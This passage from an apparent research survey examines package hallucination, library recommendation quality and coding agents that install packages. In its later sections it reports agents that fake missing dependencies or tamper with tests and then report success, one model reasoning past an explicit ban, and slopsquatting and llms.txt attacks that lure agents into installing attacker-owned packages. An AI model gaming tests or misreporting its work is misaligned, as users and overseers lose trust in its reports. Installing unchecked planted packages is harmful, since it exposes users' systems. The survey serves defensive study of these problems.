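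The researchers also ran full fine-tuning on the same 50 prompts, which cut DeepSeek Coder's rate to 1.9% on those prompts but only to 21.4% on new ones. The original study used far more prompts, which are harder for a model to memorise. Still, this result adds to the suspicion that some of the original study's success came from testing models on questions they had been trained on.

A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model has nearly stopped naming packages. After full fine-tuning, Llama named no packages, real or invented, in its `pip install` commands. ROME, a method for editing single facts, had the same effect. BOUND avoided this in most tests. On new prompts, the share of answers with at least one real package rose for DeepSeek Coder and Llama, but fell from 80% to 74% for Qwen3. Without the part of the training that encourages real names, the average share dropped to 15%.

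### Prevention and a final check

In their original study, Spracklen and colleagues preferred prevention to filters, partly because an attacker can defeat a lookup by registering the invented name. They also argued that prevention needs less maintenance and gives more reliable output.

Attackers can undermine retraining too. Fine-tuning, unlearning and model editing all need some way to tell real names from invented ones, and so far researchers have used the registry. Spracklen and colleagues explain in *LLM Ghostbusters* that if an attacker registered an invented name before the training, the method would count the name as real and make the model recommend it more often, and nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. They recommend training only with a registry list that somebody has checked for such names, and a filter could use the same list.

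Retraining and retrieval are probably no easier to maintain than a plain lookup. Someone has to repeat the training for every new version of a model, and update the retrieval database as packages appear and disappear. A lookup needs only the current list of package names.

The two approaches also reduce different risks. To illustrate, we can use DeepSeek Coder's rates from the original study and assume that attackers or others have registered 1% of the invented names, roughly the share Churilov found after six months.

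| Per 1,000 recommended names | Invented | Left after a perfect lookup |
|---|---|---|
| No prevention | 161 | 1.6 |
| Retrieval | 122 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 27 | 0.3 |

The lookup alone prevents far more failed installs than fine-tuning alone, but it doesn't catch invented names that someone has registered. Fine-tuning reduces these by the same factor as other invented names, provided that the training list doesn't include them. Attackers could then find out which names the retrained model still invents and register those. They would have fewer names to choose from, but users of that model would encounter each one about as often as before.

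Preventing hallucinations also makes a filter less disruptive. If an answer lists three packages and each has an independent 16.14% chance of being invented, a perfect lookup will stop 41% of answers. If each has a 2.66% chance, it will stop 8%. People are more likely to read a warning they rarely see, and a pipeline that asks the model to try again will spend less time retrying.

Researchers who first favoured prevention have since moved towards combining it with filters. Zheng and colleagues tested retrieval and self-refinement because they considered filters fragile, but after modest results they called for stronger checks by programming tools. They propose a checker that can tell a crate from a standard-library module, search the registry for similar names, and compare the code with the project's list of dependencies. The unlearning researchers say their method doesn't replace a check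 when the model is in use. They see retraining as protection where nobody has installed a checker, and they note that a checker must run on every answer and that the model may invent another name when it tries again.

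## Evaluations of whether an existing library suits the task

A model can stop inventing packages and still give bad advice about which ones to use. A filter can bring the hallucination rate to zero by deleting every package name in an answer, which leaves the user with no recommendation. It can also leave the user with a real package that does something else, as when a mask turns google-protobuf into google-auth. A package that fits the task may still have no active maintainer or carry a licence that the user's company can't accept. Researchers have measured some of these problems in models' answers but have rarely tested whether a filter makes them better or worse.

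### A score for useful recommendations

Djire and colleagues introduced a measure called Package Utility (PU) to expose defences that lower the hallucination rate by recommending less. They had written each coding task from the description of one popular package, the seed. For each task they built a reference set from the seed and the packages whose descriptions were most similar to the seed's. If $G$ is the set of packages in the answer, $R$ is the reference set and $U$ is the overlap between them, then

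$$\text{precision}=\frac{|U|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|U|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{PU}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An answer that is empty or matches nothing scores 0. For any other answer, the formula simplifies to $2|U|/(|G|+|R|)$.

Suppose the seed is requests, a package for fetching web pages, and the reference set is requests, httpx, aiohttp, urllib3 and httplib2. A model recommends requests, httpx, beautifulsoup4 and an invented package, webfetchkit. Two of the four names match, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/5 and PU is 4/9, or 44 out of 100. If a filter deletes webfetchkit, PU rises to 4/8, or 50. If the filter also deletes requests by mistake, only one of the two remaining names matches, and PU falls to 2/7, or 29.

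An invented name is never in the reference set, so a filter that deletes only invented names can't lower PU. If every name in an answer is invented, the answer's PU is 0 both before and after filtering, but its Macro-PHR score becomes perfect once the filter has emptied it.

The study's scores were low and depended heavily on the size of the reference set. Averaged over models and methods, PU was 15.5 when the reference set held only the seed and 4.3 when it held ten packages. Precision rose slightly, from 13.1% to 14.8%, while recall fell from 23.4% to 2.7%.

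Most of that fall comes from how the score is calculated. An answer that names only the seed scores 100 when the set has one package and 18 (2/11 as a percentage) when it has ten. Someone who needs to fetch a web page wants one good library, so an answer listing ten would be worse advice, even though it would score higher.

The recall figures also show that the larger set seldom matched anything new. The average answer contained 0.23 matches with one package in the set and 0.27 with ten, so the nine extra packages together added about one match for every 28 answers. Djire and colleagues conclude that models know only a narrow range of related packages. Another possibility is that the nine packages were poor alternatives. A package's description can resemble another's because it is an add-on for that package or an abandoned copy of it. An attacker who copied a popular package's description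 could also get a malicious package counted as useful.

The team also tried a reference set made from the packages the same model used when it wrote a complete program for the task. Mean PU rose to 21.0. This test is closer to real use, but it mainly measures whether the packages a model lists match the ones in its own code. A model that lists an unsuitable package and then imports it would score well.

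Greedy decoding had the highest PU under every version of the reference set. The comparison of seven methods seems to leave out retrieval, which had the lowest hallucination rate of all, so it can't show whether retrieval led models to useful packages or just to real ones.

PU also gives 0 to an answer that correctly recommends no package, which would be unfair on ordinary questions that need none.

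### Popularity, maintenance and licences

Latendresse and colleagues examined the quality of the 47 third-party libraries that their six models imported for Stack Overflow questions. The libraries were old and popular, and they seemed to be in good condition. Half of them had at least 1,140 dependent projects each. The median SourceRank, a Libraries.io score that reflects a project's quality and activity, was 23 out of 30. The median library depended directly on only one other package.

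The paper is less clear about how often the libraries were updated. It gives a median "version frequency" of 0.64, which it treats both as releases per month and as the number of months between releases. The first would mean a typical library had a release about every 47 days, and the second about every 19 days. Either rate would count as active maintenance.

Licences were rarely a problem. Counting each library once for every model that imported it, 164 of 181 cases (91%) had a permissive licence, such as MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0. These licences allow people to use a library in closed commercial products with few conditions, whereas copyleft licences require people who distribute modified versions to share their changes on the same terms.

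The exceptions look milder than the paper suggests. It classes certifi, which only DeepSeek V3 imported, as copyleft, but certifi's licence covers only changes to its own files. It classes the plotting library matplotlib as weak copyleft, although lawyers and developers generally treat that licence as permissive.

The other exceptions were sklearn, imblearn and myapp, which had no declared licence on PyPI. The same three names had passed the team's registry lookup, although they weren't the packages to install. A rule that flagged packages with no declared licence would have caught all three and none of the other 44 libraries. Such a rule is easy to add to a filter and would help with placeholders and deprecated names, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who can declare a licence in one line.

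To check whether the models were relying on questions they had seen in training, the team repeated the analysis with 71 newer questions. The median number of GitHub stars was higher for the newer set (10,400 compared with 6,962), but no difference between the two sets was statistically significant. With so few libraries, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

None of these figures measures whether a library suited the question. A popular, well-maintained package with a permissive licence can still be the wrong tool, and the study didn't run the code or compare the libraries with alternatives.

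### The right library in the wrong version

A good library can also have insecure releases. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks and asked for version numbers with the code. Among the tasks where a model gave versions, 37% to 56% included at least one release with a publicly known security flaw. In most of these cases, the flaw had become public before the model's knowledge cutoff.

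In one example, a model chose version 41.0.3 of the cryptography library, which installs normally but has seven known flaws. Filters that check a library's name, popularity or licence would approve it.

The rates don't measure how many programs were open to attack, because a flaw may be in a function the program never calls. Wang and colleagues also chose tasks so that less common libraries appeared about as often as numpy and pandas, which makes the rates a poor estimate for everyday questions.

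The versions also often failed to work. When the models wrote the version in a comment beside each import, only 20% to 63% of the results passed a check that the packages installed and were compatible with the code. Failed installation was the main reason for not passing. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying versions from an outside source greatly reduced both problems.

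Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, found that even Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated library release in 29% of its runs as a coding agent. Users can avoid much of this problem by deleting the version number, because pip then normally fetches the newest compatible release.

### How strongly models prefer familiar libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models choose well-known libraries when the user doesn't name one. It covered eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B. The first test used 525 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, after the researchers removed any task that mentioned a library used in its reference solution. Each model answered every task three times and had to use at least one external library.

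All eight models used NumPy, pandas and matplotlib most. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. This count may overstate how often the models used NumPy unnecessarily, because it seems to pool all the models, so a task would be included if even one of its 24 answers used NumPy. A reference solution is also only one way to solve a task, so using a different library isn't necessarily a mistake.

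Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, which Twist and colleagues also consider a sign of low diversity, given the thousands of popular ones on PyPI. But the reference solutions used only 34, so the models may have had little reason to use more.

The second test gives better evidence of strong preferences. The team asked each model 100 times to write the initial code for each of five projects, such as a web server or a web scraper. The table compares the libraries that the models used most with newer or faster-growing alternatives.

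| Task | Usual choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Web server project | Flask, 88% of answers | FastAPI, 9% |
| Distributed computing project | Dask, 52% of answers | Ray, 16%; Celery, 0.4% |
| BigCodeBench tasks, data tables | pandas, 58% of tasks | Polars, none |
| BigCodeBench tasks, charts | matplotlib, 57% of tasks | Plotly, one task |

These percentages don't show how often a model passed over a better library. The team picked the alternatives by how quickly they were gaining GitHub stars, which measures enthusiasm rather than fit. Flask is a reasonable choice for a small web server, and many users already know it. To measure how often models choose unsuitable libraries, researchers would need tasks with requirements that one library meets and another doesn't, such as processing a data file too large for pandas to load.

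The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web servers and Flask in 39%, while five of the eight models never used FastAPI. Qwen2.5-Coder used Ray in every answer to the distributed computing prompt and accounts for most of Ray's 16%.

The models' explicit advice often differed from their code. The team asked each model to rank the best libraries for the five projects, then compared its rankings with how often it had used each library. The agreement was statistically significant in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and project. The lists were short, so the comparison probably missed some real agreement. Still, a user who cares about the choice should ask the model to compare libraries before it writes the program.

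Such a comparison may also miss small advantages. *LibRec* (2025), a benchmark in which models recommend a replacement for a library, reports many failures where the new library's advantage was a subtle improvement in features.

Newer models sometimes choose a newer library over a more established one. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code, a coding agent, with three models from late 2025 and early 2026. For managing the state of a web application, the agent made the newer library Zustand its first choice in 57 of 88 cases. It never put Redux first, although Redux has long been widely used. For testing, it chose Vitest 101 times and the older Jest 7 times. In 12% of all answers with a clear choice, it wrote its own solution instead of using an existing tool.

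These choices are still highly concentrated, but on a partly different set of tools. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a tool is chosen because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data. They used Claude Code to extract the choices from its own answers. Their company, Amplifying (2026), sells software makers reports on how often coding agents choose their products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

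Models may use a wider range of libraries when they work on existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed on GitHub and found imports of 3,988 different external libraries. Only 1.3% of the changes added a new dependency. In the others, agents mostly imported libraries that the project already had, so the variety reflects developers' earlier choices more than the agents' preferences.

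### Re-ranking to favour less popular libraries

A program that works on finished answers can also reorder them. Re-ranking gives each recommended library a new score, sorts the list by that score and may drop the lowest entries. Di Sipio, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Popularity Bias in Third-Party Library Recommendations Using LLMs*, used a popularity penalty of this kind to help models suggest less familiar Java libraries. They gave Llama models the description of a project and its existing dependencies, and asked for further libraries that would suit it. The prompt also told the models to avoid popular ones. The penalty used the score

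$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\text{popularity rank}+1}$$

The "rank" is apparently the number of projects that use the library. A library used by 9 projects would score 0.1, and one used by 999 would score 0.001. Di Sipio and colleagues don't explain how they combined this score with the model's own order. If they multiplied it by a relevance score, the less popular library would win unless the other was at least 100 times as relevant, so relevance would have almost no influence.

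The team tested the penalty on Llama 3 8B. In the table, precision is the share of recommendations that matched the libraries listed as correct for the project, and recall is the share of those listed libraries that the model recommended. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that was recommended for at least one project. The last column, expected popularity complement (EPC), should be higher when the correct recommendations are less popular.

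| Set-up | Precision | Recall | Coverage | EPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.47 | 0.20 | 58% | 40% |
| Penalty | 0.67 | 0.16 | 40% | 10% |
| Penalty and fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.17 | 55% | 60% |

On its own, the penalty had nearly the opposite of its intended effect. The recommendations became more precise, but they covered fewer libraries, and the correct recommendations were for more popular libraries. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes an increase in diversity to both fine-tuning and the penalty. With both, the EPC rose above its starting level, but coverage stayed slightly below its starting level. The team never tested fine-tuning without the penalty, so the improvement may be due to fine-tuning alone.

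The penalty may have worked mainly by shortening the lists. If precision and recall behave like totals over all projects, the number of recommendations fell by about 44%. Shorter lists would explain the lower coverage but not why the remaining libraries were more popular. That could happen if someone mistakenly entered ordinary ranks into the formula, with 1 for the most popular library, because popular libraries would then get the highest scores.

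Nobody checked whether the recommended libraries existed, and the paper's sample output suggests that some didn't. The ten names in the sample include `org.bitbucket.direvtor:javalin`, but the web framework Javalin comes from `io.javalin:javalin`. They also include `io.jsonwebtoken:jsonwebtoken`, but that publisher's package is called jjwt.

An invented library would lower precision, because it can't match a correct answer. But unless the team removed it first, it would raise coverage, which counts different names. Some of the 58% coverage without the penalty may therefore come from libraries that don't exist.

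The penalty also favours invented names, because a library that doesn't exist has no users and so gets the highest possible score, 1/(0+1). A malicious package registered yesterday would score almost as high. A re-ranker that promotes obscure libraries therefore needs to run after a filter that checks whether the packages exist and deserve trust.

### The conflict with popularity thresholds

A security filter that requires a minimum download count also excludes small libraries that may suit an unusual task better than any popular one. But encouraging models to recommend a wider variety of libraries may lead to more invented names, since the two were correlated in Spracklen's data.

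A higher download threshold narrows the choice of libraries more. FastAPI, Polars, Plotly and Ray are all widely used and would easily pass a minimum of 1,000 downloads, so that filter wouldn't cause a model to prefer Flask or pandas, and dropping it wouldn't remove the preference. A minimum of 100,000 would be much more restrictive. According to Twist and colleagues, just over 7,000 Python libraries had more downloads than that in July 2025, which is about 1% of the names on PyPI.

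Short allow-lists are stricter still. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment, proposes giving coding tools a list of approved libraries for each decision, made up of the five candidates most downloaded over 90 days. Another version would prohibit those same libraries. The experiment should show whether a list changes what the tools choose, but it will measure only whether the chosen library is on the list, not whether the choice is better.

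Another argument for popular libraries, apart from security, is that models may use them more successfully. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) compared results on 17 programming tasks across six sets of frameworks and found that models succeeded more often with the popular ones. A better-designed but less familiar library may still be a worse choice if the model can't use it correctly.

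The same paper argues that this advantage grows over time, because developers move towards the frameworks that models handle well and publish more code that later models train on. The experiment measured the models' success rates but did not test this cycle. A download threshold could strengthen the cycle, because a new library would have to become popular without the assistant's help before the assistant could recommend it.

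A filter could do less harm by asking the user to confirm little-used packages instead of rejecting them, much like the obscurity alert that Vaidya's team suggested. It could then rank the accepted packages by how well they meet the task's requirements. The ranking is the difficult part, because neither the similarity of two descriptions nor the number of GitHub stars shows whether a library can do the job.

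## Tests of coding agents that install packages themselves

In most of the experiments so far, a model recommends a package and a person decides whether to install it. A coding agent, which consists of a model and a harness, can run the install command itself. The harness is the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results to the model until the task is finished. Some harnesses require the user to approve each command, and others can run every command automatically.

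Unlike a model that only writes an answer, an agent can look up a package before using it and see the error message when an installation fails. In Sharma and colleagues' autumn 2026 test of YUL, a dependency-checking tool, Claude Opus 5.5 consulted the main Java registry before declaring a dependency in 24 of 30 runs. But an agent may also install a package and run its code before a person has seen the package's name.

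Agents that work on existing projects rarely choose new packages. In the code changes that Twist and Zhang examined, when agents added a package, they specified a version three quarters of the time. An agent setting up a project for the first time may install dozens of packages at once, but it mostly takes their names from the project's files and instructions. A wrong name in these may come from a person or another model.

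### Agents with search tools in 2025

Park (2025), in *Slopsquatting*, tested coding agents for Trend Micro, a company that sells security products and so has an interest in the threat. The test had three stages:

1. A model wrote 100 web development tasks. Its instructions were to make each task require several Python libraries created in the past 12 months.
2. Eleven models without agent tools wrote programs for the tasks, and another step extracted the package names.
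3. Park took the ten tasks with the most invented names and ran them by hand in three agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Cursor also had add-ons for reading documentation, breaking down tasks and searching the web.

The plain models invented no names for most of the 100 tasks, but typically two to four for the hardest ones. Park reports that the agents roughly halved the rate, usually to one or two names, and that Cursor with its add-ons did best.

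The agents' advantage may be smaller than measured. Park chose the tasks on which the plain models had done worst, so the same models might also have improved on a second attempt. Some of the errors counted against the plain models were probably not errors either. In one GPT-4o answer, Park counted opentelemetry as invented, but it is the correct import name for the package opentelemetry-api.

The appendix lists five agent runs with 11 missing names, eight of which were already in the tasks. One task asked for Nebula, StarDB, AuthFusion, WaveSocket and ChronoTask, and gave each a release date. The model that wrote the task had presumably made most of them up. Codex CLI used all five, and four weren't on PyPI. The fifth, chronotask, passed because PyPI had a project with that name, but Park doesn't say whether that project was the scheduler the task described.

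These runs therefore mostly show that agents accept a fake name from the user. Newer models have the same weakness. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports that 16 of 17 models complied with a request to use dotenv-vault-lite, which isn't on npm. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in that study, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft.

Of the remaining three names in Park's appendix, Claude Code added one, opentelemetry-instrumentation-litestar, which follows the naming pattern of real OpenTelemetry packages. Cursor listed the other two, serverless and serverless-python-requirements, for a Python program, but both are npm packages. Park suggests that Cursor picked up such names from web pages about other languages. A web search can confirm that a package exists but may not show which installer can fetch it.

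Park says Cursor's package names are checked against a live index, but based on the report's descriptions, none of the add-ons looks up names on PyPI. Such a lookup would have caught all 11 missing names.

An agent can also invent a package name after reading an error message. In a separate trial, OpenAI's Deep Research wrote a program that crashed, then suggested fixing it by installing starlette-reverse-proxy, which wasn't on PyPI.

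The test took place in spring 2025 with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Newer models have since replaced them, so the counts are weak evidence about today's agents.

### Agents in 2026

No comparable test seems to measure how often 2026 agents invent package names in ordinary work. The closest is a small control experiment in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026). Agents were given a project that imported Celery, a Python package for running background jobs, but whose documentation didn't specify what to install. All seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, chose the right package every time. This was an easy case, because Celery is well known and its import name matches its install name.

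Their main experiment tested whether agents notice a wrong name that someone else has written. Agents had to set up Python projects in which a file or the instructions contained a misspelled package name. The researchers tried 40 such names with nine combinations of harness and model, three times each. The agents tried to install the wrong package in 91 of the 1,080 runs, or 8%. Of those 91 runs, 46 used Cursor.

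Nearly every agent caught obvious misspellings such as tranformers. Names that differed only in a hyphen or full stop, such as azurecore for azure-core, were harder to catch. Cursor tried to install the wrong name in 28 of 30 such runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 never did. In 68 of the 91 failures, the agent pointed out the problem, but only after running the install command. If an attacker had owned the name, harmful code could already have run.

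The results depended on the harness as well as the model. On the two kinds of name that caused most of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf explain that the model ran the install line from the instructions in Claude Code, but in Copilot CLI it first rewrote the project's manifest, the file that lists its dependencies. Writing out the names may have made the model more likely to catch the mistake. Claude Code did better against some other attacks, so neither harness was safer overall.

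Agents were much less willing to follow install instructions in error messages than in a project's own documentation. In one scenario, the program failed and displayed an error message with an instruction to install data-utils, a real but unrelated package. All nine combinations refused to install it in every run.

A field test shows that this trust extends to real companies. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a press report about the test. Researchers at an Israeli start-up examined 8,265 llms.txt files, which websites publish as guides for AI agents, and found 120 that pointed to unregistered packages or web domains. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that would contact their server when run.

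The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Process records showed that Claude, Codex and a third agent, Hermes, were involved in the installations. These agents took the names from companies' documentation rather than inventing them, much as agents could take react-codeshift from a skill file. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* mentions hallucinated as well as outdated documentation, so models may have invented some of the names earlier. The test's failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents read the files without installing anything.

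### Checking the manifest

YUL checks package names and versions when an agent tries to write them to a manifest. It uses a hook, which is a program that the harness runs at a fixed point and that can block the agent's next step. The check works as follows:

1. The agent tries to save a manifest, such as requirements.txt for Python or package.json for JavaScript.
2. YUL intercepts the new text before it reaches the disk and extracts the dependencies.
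3. It looks up each package's latest release in the registry.
4. If a package doesn't exist, or the manifest rules out its latest release, YUL blocks the change and sends the agent a message explaining what to fix.
5. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new version in the same way.

In Sharma's example, an agent tries to write numpy 1.26.4, a version of pandas below 3, and numpyfast. YUL prompts it to use numpy 2.5.4, allow pandas 3.0.6, and replace numpyfast with a real package. YUL also checks install commands that specify a version, but it lets the others through because they normally fetch the latest release. The command `pip install numpyfast` would therefore apparently pass, and pip would then report that the package doesn't exist.

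The researchers tested YUL on 60 programming tasks based on the most downloaded packages in six ecosystems. They ran each task three times with YUL and three times without, using both Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode, for a total of 720 runs. The test mainly measured how often the agents declared outdated versions. Without YUL, DeepSeek did so in 39% of the runs that used the expected package, compared with 29% for Opus.

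All 60 runs for GitHub Actions, a service for automated builds, had this problem. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent declared an outdated version in Python or JavaScript, largely because they used commands that automatically look up the latest release.

With YUL installed, 39 of the 42 Opus runs that began with an outdated version ended with the latest one, as did 52 of 54 DeepSeek runs. In the two DeepSeek failures, the suggested versions were newer than the model's training data, and it treated YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. Opus never raised this possibility, probably because Claude Code instructs it to treat messages from hooks as if they came from the user.

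These results don't show whether the programs worked with the new versions. Moving to the latest release can break code that a model wrote for an older one. Some old versions were also deliberate choices, such as a Kotlin release that still supported an old version of Java.

There is much less evidence about invented package names. The researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up, and YUL blocked the change. They report only one such staged case and don't say how many invented names appeared in the other runs. There were probably few, because the tasks were based on the most popular packages.

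YUL keeps an unregistered name out of the manifest, where it could otherwise remain until an attacker registered it. Apart from that, YUL seems to add little to the error an installer would give anyway for such a name.

### Guards at install time

An install-time guard acts later, when the agent or a person runs the installer. Sharma and colleagues mention Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, which block packages that appear in a malware database. These guards can stop a harmful package that YUL would accept, but only after someone has reported it. They don't block a version for being outdated.

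Bagmar and Saraf tested four harnesses, none of which checked package names before installation, so they wrote a hook for Claude Code. It intercepts `pip install` and checks, among other things, whether the package exists, how old it is, whether its name resembles that of a popular package and whether the version has known security flaws. The table compares the three kinds of guard.

| Guard | Name that nobody has registered | Harmful package under a newly registered name | Outdated version |
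|---|---|---|---|
| YUL | blocks it in a manifest | accepts its latest release | blocks it |
| Bagmar and Saraf's hook | blocks it | can block it for being too new | blocks it if it has a known flaw |
| Malware database | leaves the installer to fail | blocks it once someone has reported it | accepts it |

The hook caught the problem in 10 of 11 scenarios. It missed only data-utils, which is on PyPI and looks like an ordinary package, though every agent had refused to install it. The researchers built the hook for these same scenarios, so it may do worse against new attacks. The name and source checks also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, including tomli, whose name is one letter away from toml. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for less popular packages.

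The hook reads only the `pip install` command. An agent can accidentally bypass it by running `uv sync`, which installs whatever the project's files list. YUL would have checked those names if the agent had written them, but not if they were already in the files.

### When an agent can't get a package

When a package name is rejected, an agent may write a substitute for the package. Robin Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested this with small projects that needed a package the agent couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a company's private server. Each project's tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake version of the package or tampered with the tests. Matter counted both as fabrication.

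Matter began with two existing agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, which set up software projects automatically. In almost all of the early runs, they tried to install a package, failed and then created a fake one. Both usually reported success. Adding a rule to SetupX's prompt that forbade substitutes reduced fabrication from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24.

In the logs, the model, Qwen3.5-Plus, cites the rule and then gives reasons for not following it. In one run it wrote that it should report failure, then that a fake package was acceptable because "it's providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

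Matter then built a simpler agent to compare possible remedies. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended in fabrication.

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16 | 16 |
| a tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| a general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| the policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| the policy with a ban on substitutes | 14 | 3 |
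| the policy with the ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| the ban in the main prompt, with an instruction to stop | 3 | 0 |
| the same prompt and the reporting tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The reporting tool made no difference on its own, and the explicit ban worked best when the agent also had a clear way to stop. With the ban in the main prompt but no reporting tool, Qwen fabricated in only 3 runs, but it kept trying in the other 13 until it reached the 60-step limit. There were only two test projects, so small differences between the rows mean little.

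The best remedy didn't transfer easily to the existing agents. When Matter added it to Repo2Run's usual prompt and commands, all 16 runs still ended in fabrication. The number fell to 0 only after Matter changed how the model called its tools, replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests, and removed a reminder to pass them.

A filter that only rejects names could therefore hide a failure that would otherwise be visible. If it blocks a package for checking passwords, for example, the agent might write a module with the same name that accepts every password. A registry lookup wouldn't catch this, because filters normally skip files in the user's own project.

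Matter's projects were a severe test because each needed one particular package and had no honest solution. SetupX correctly found and restored components that Matter had removed from three real projects but left available in public sources. An agent that invents a package name for a common task can also usually switch to a real package. The danger is probably greatest when the user insists on a package that doesn't exist, as in many of Park's tasks.

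When a filter rejects a package name, its message should include what the agent may do next. The message could suggest a real package, forbid the agent from writing its own substitute, and explain how to stop and ask the user. A retry loop for chat answers can end with a warning, but an agent should also be told that it may leave the task unfinished.

### Waiting before installing a new release

Some package managers can refuse releases that are too new. For example, pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has a minimumReleaseAge setting, measured in minutes. If it is set to 10080 (seven days), pnpm ignores anything published in the past week and uses an older release if one exists.

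A newly registered name has no older release, so the installation fails as if the package didn't exist. As with an age threshold in a filter, this helps only if someone discovers that the package is harmful before the wait ends.

The wait applies to every release, so if an attacker publishes a harmless package and adds malware later, the new release faces the same delay. The wait also protects against attacks on trusted packages, which checking names would not catch. Bagmar and Saraf mention a 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a popular Python package, in which malicious versions received more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. Even a one-day wait would have kept those versions out if the registry had removed them by then.

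Waiting to install new releases also delays security fixes. If a library's developers published a fix for a flaw that attackers were already using, an installer with a seven-day wait would keep installing the vulnerable release for a week unless someone made an exception. Exceptions need care, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

Waiting conflicts with YUL, which requires the latest release. If a package's latest release came out yesterday, YUL would reject the older version and the installer would refuse the new one. The agent would then have no permitted version to install, much like the agents in Matter's tests. YUL could avoid this by requiring the newest release that has passed the waiting period. Sharma and colleagues object that such delays leave projects on old versions for longer.

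A person should decide when to shorten the wait, because an agent that can edit the installer's settings could add an exception to make a failed installation succeed.
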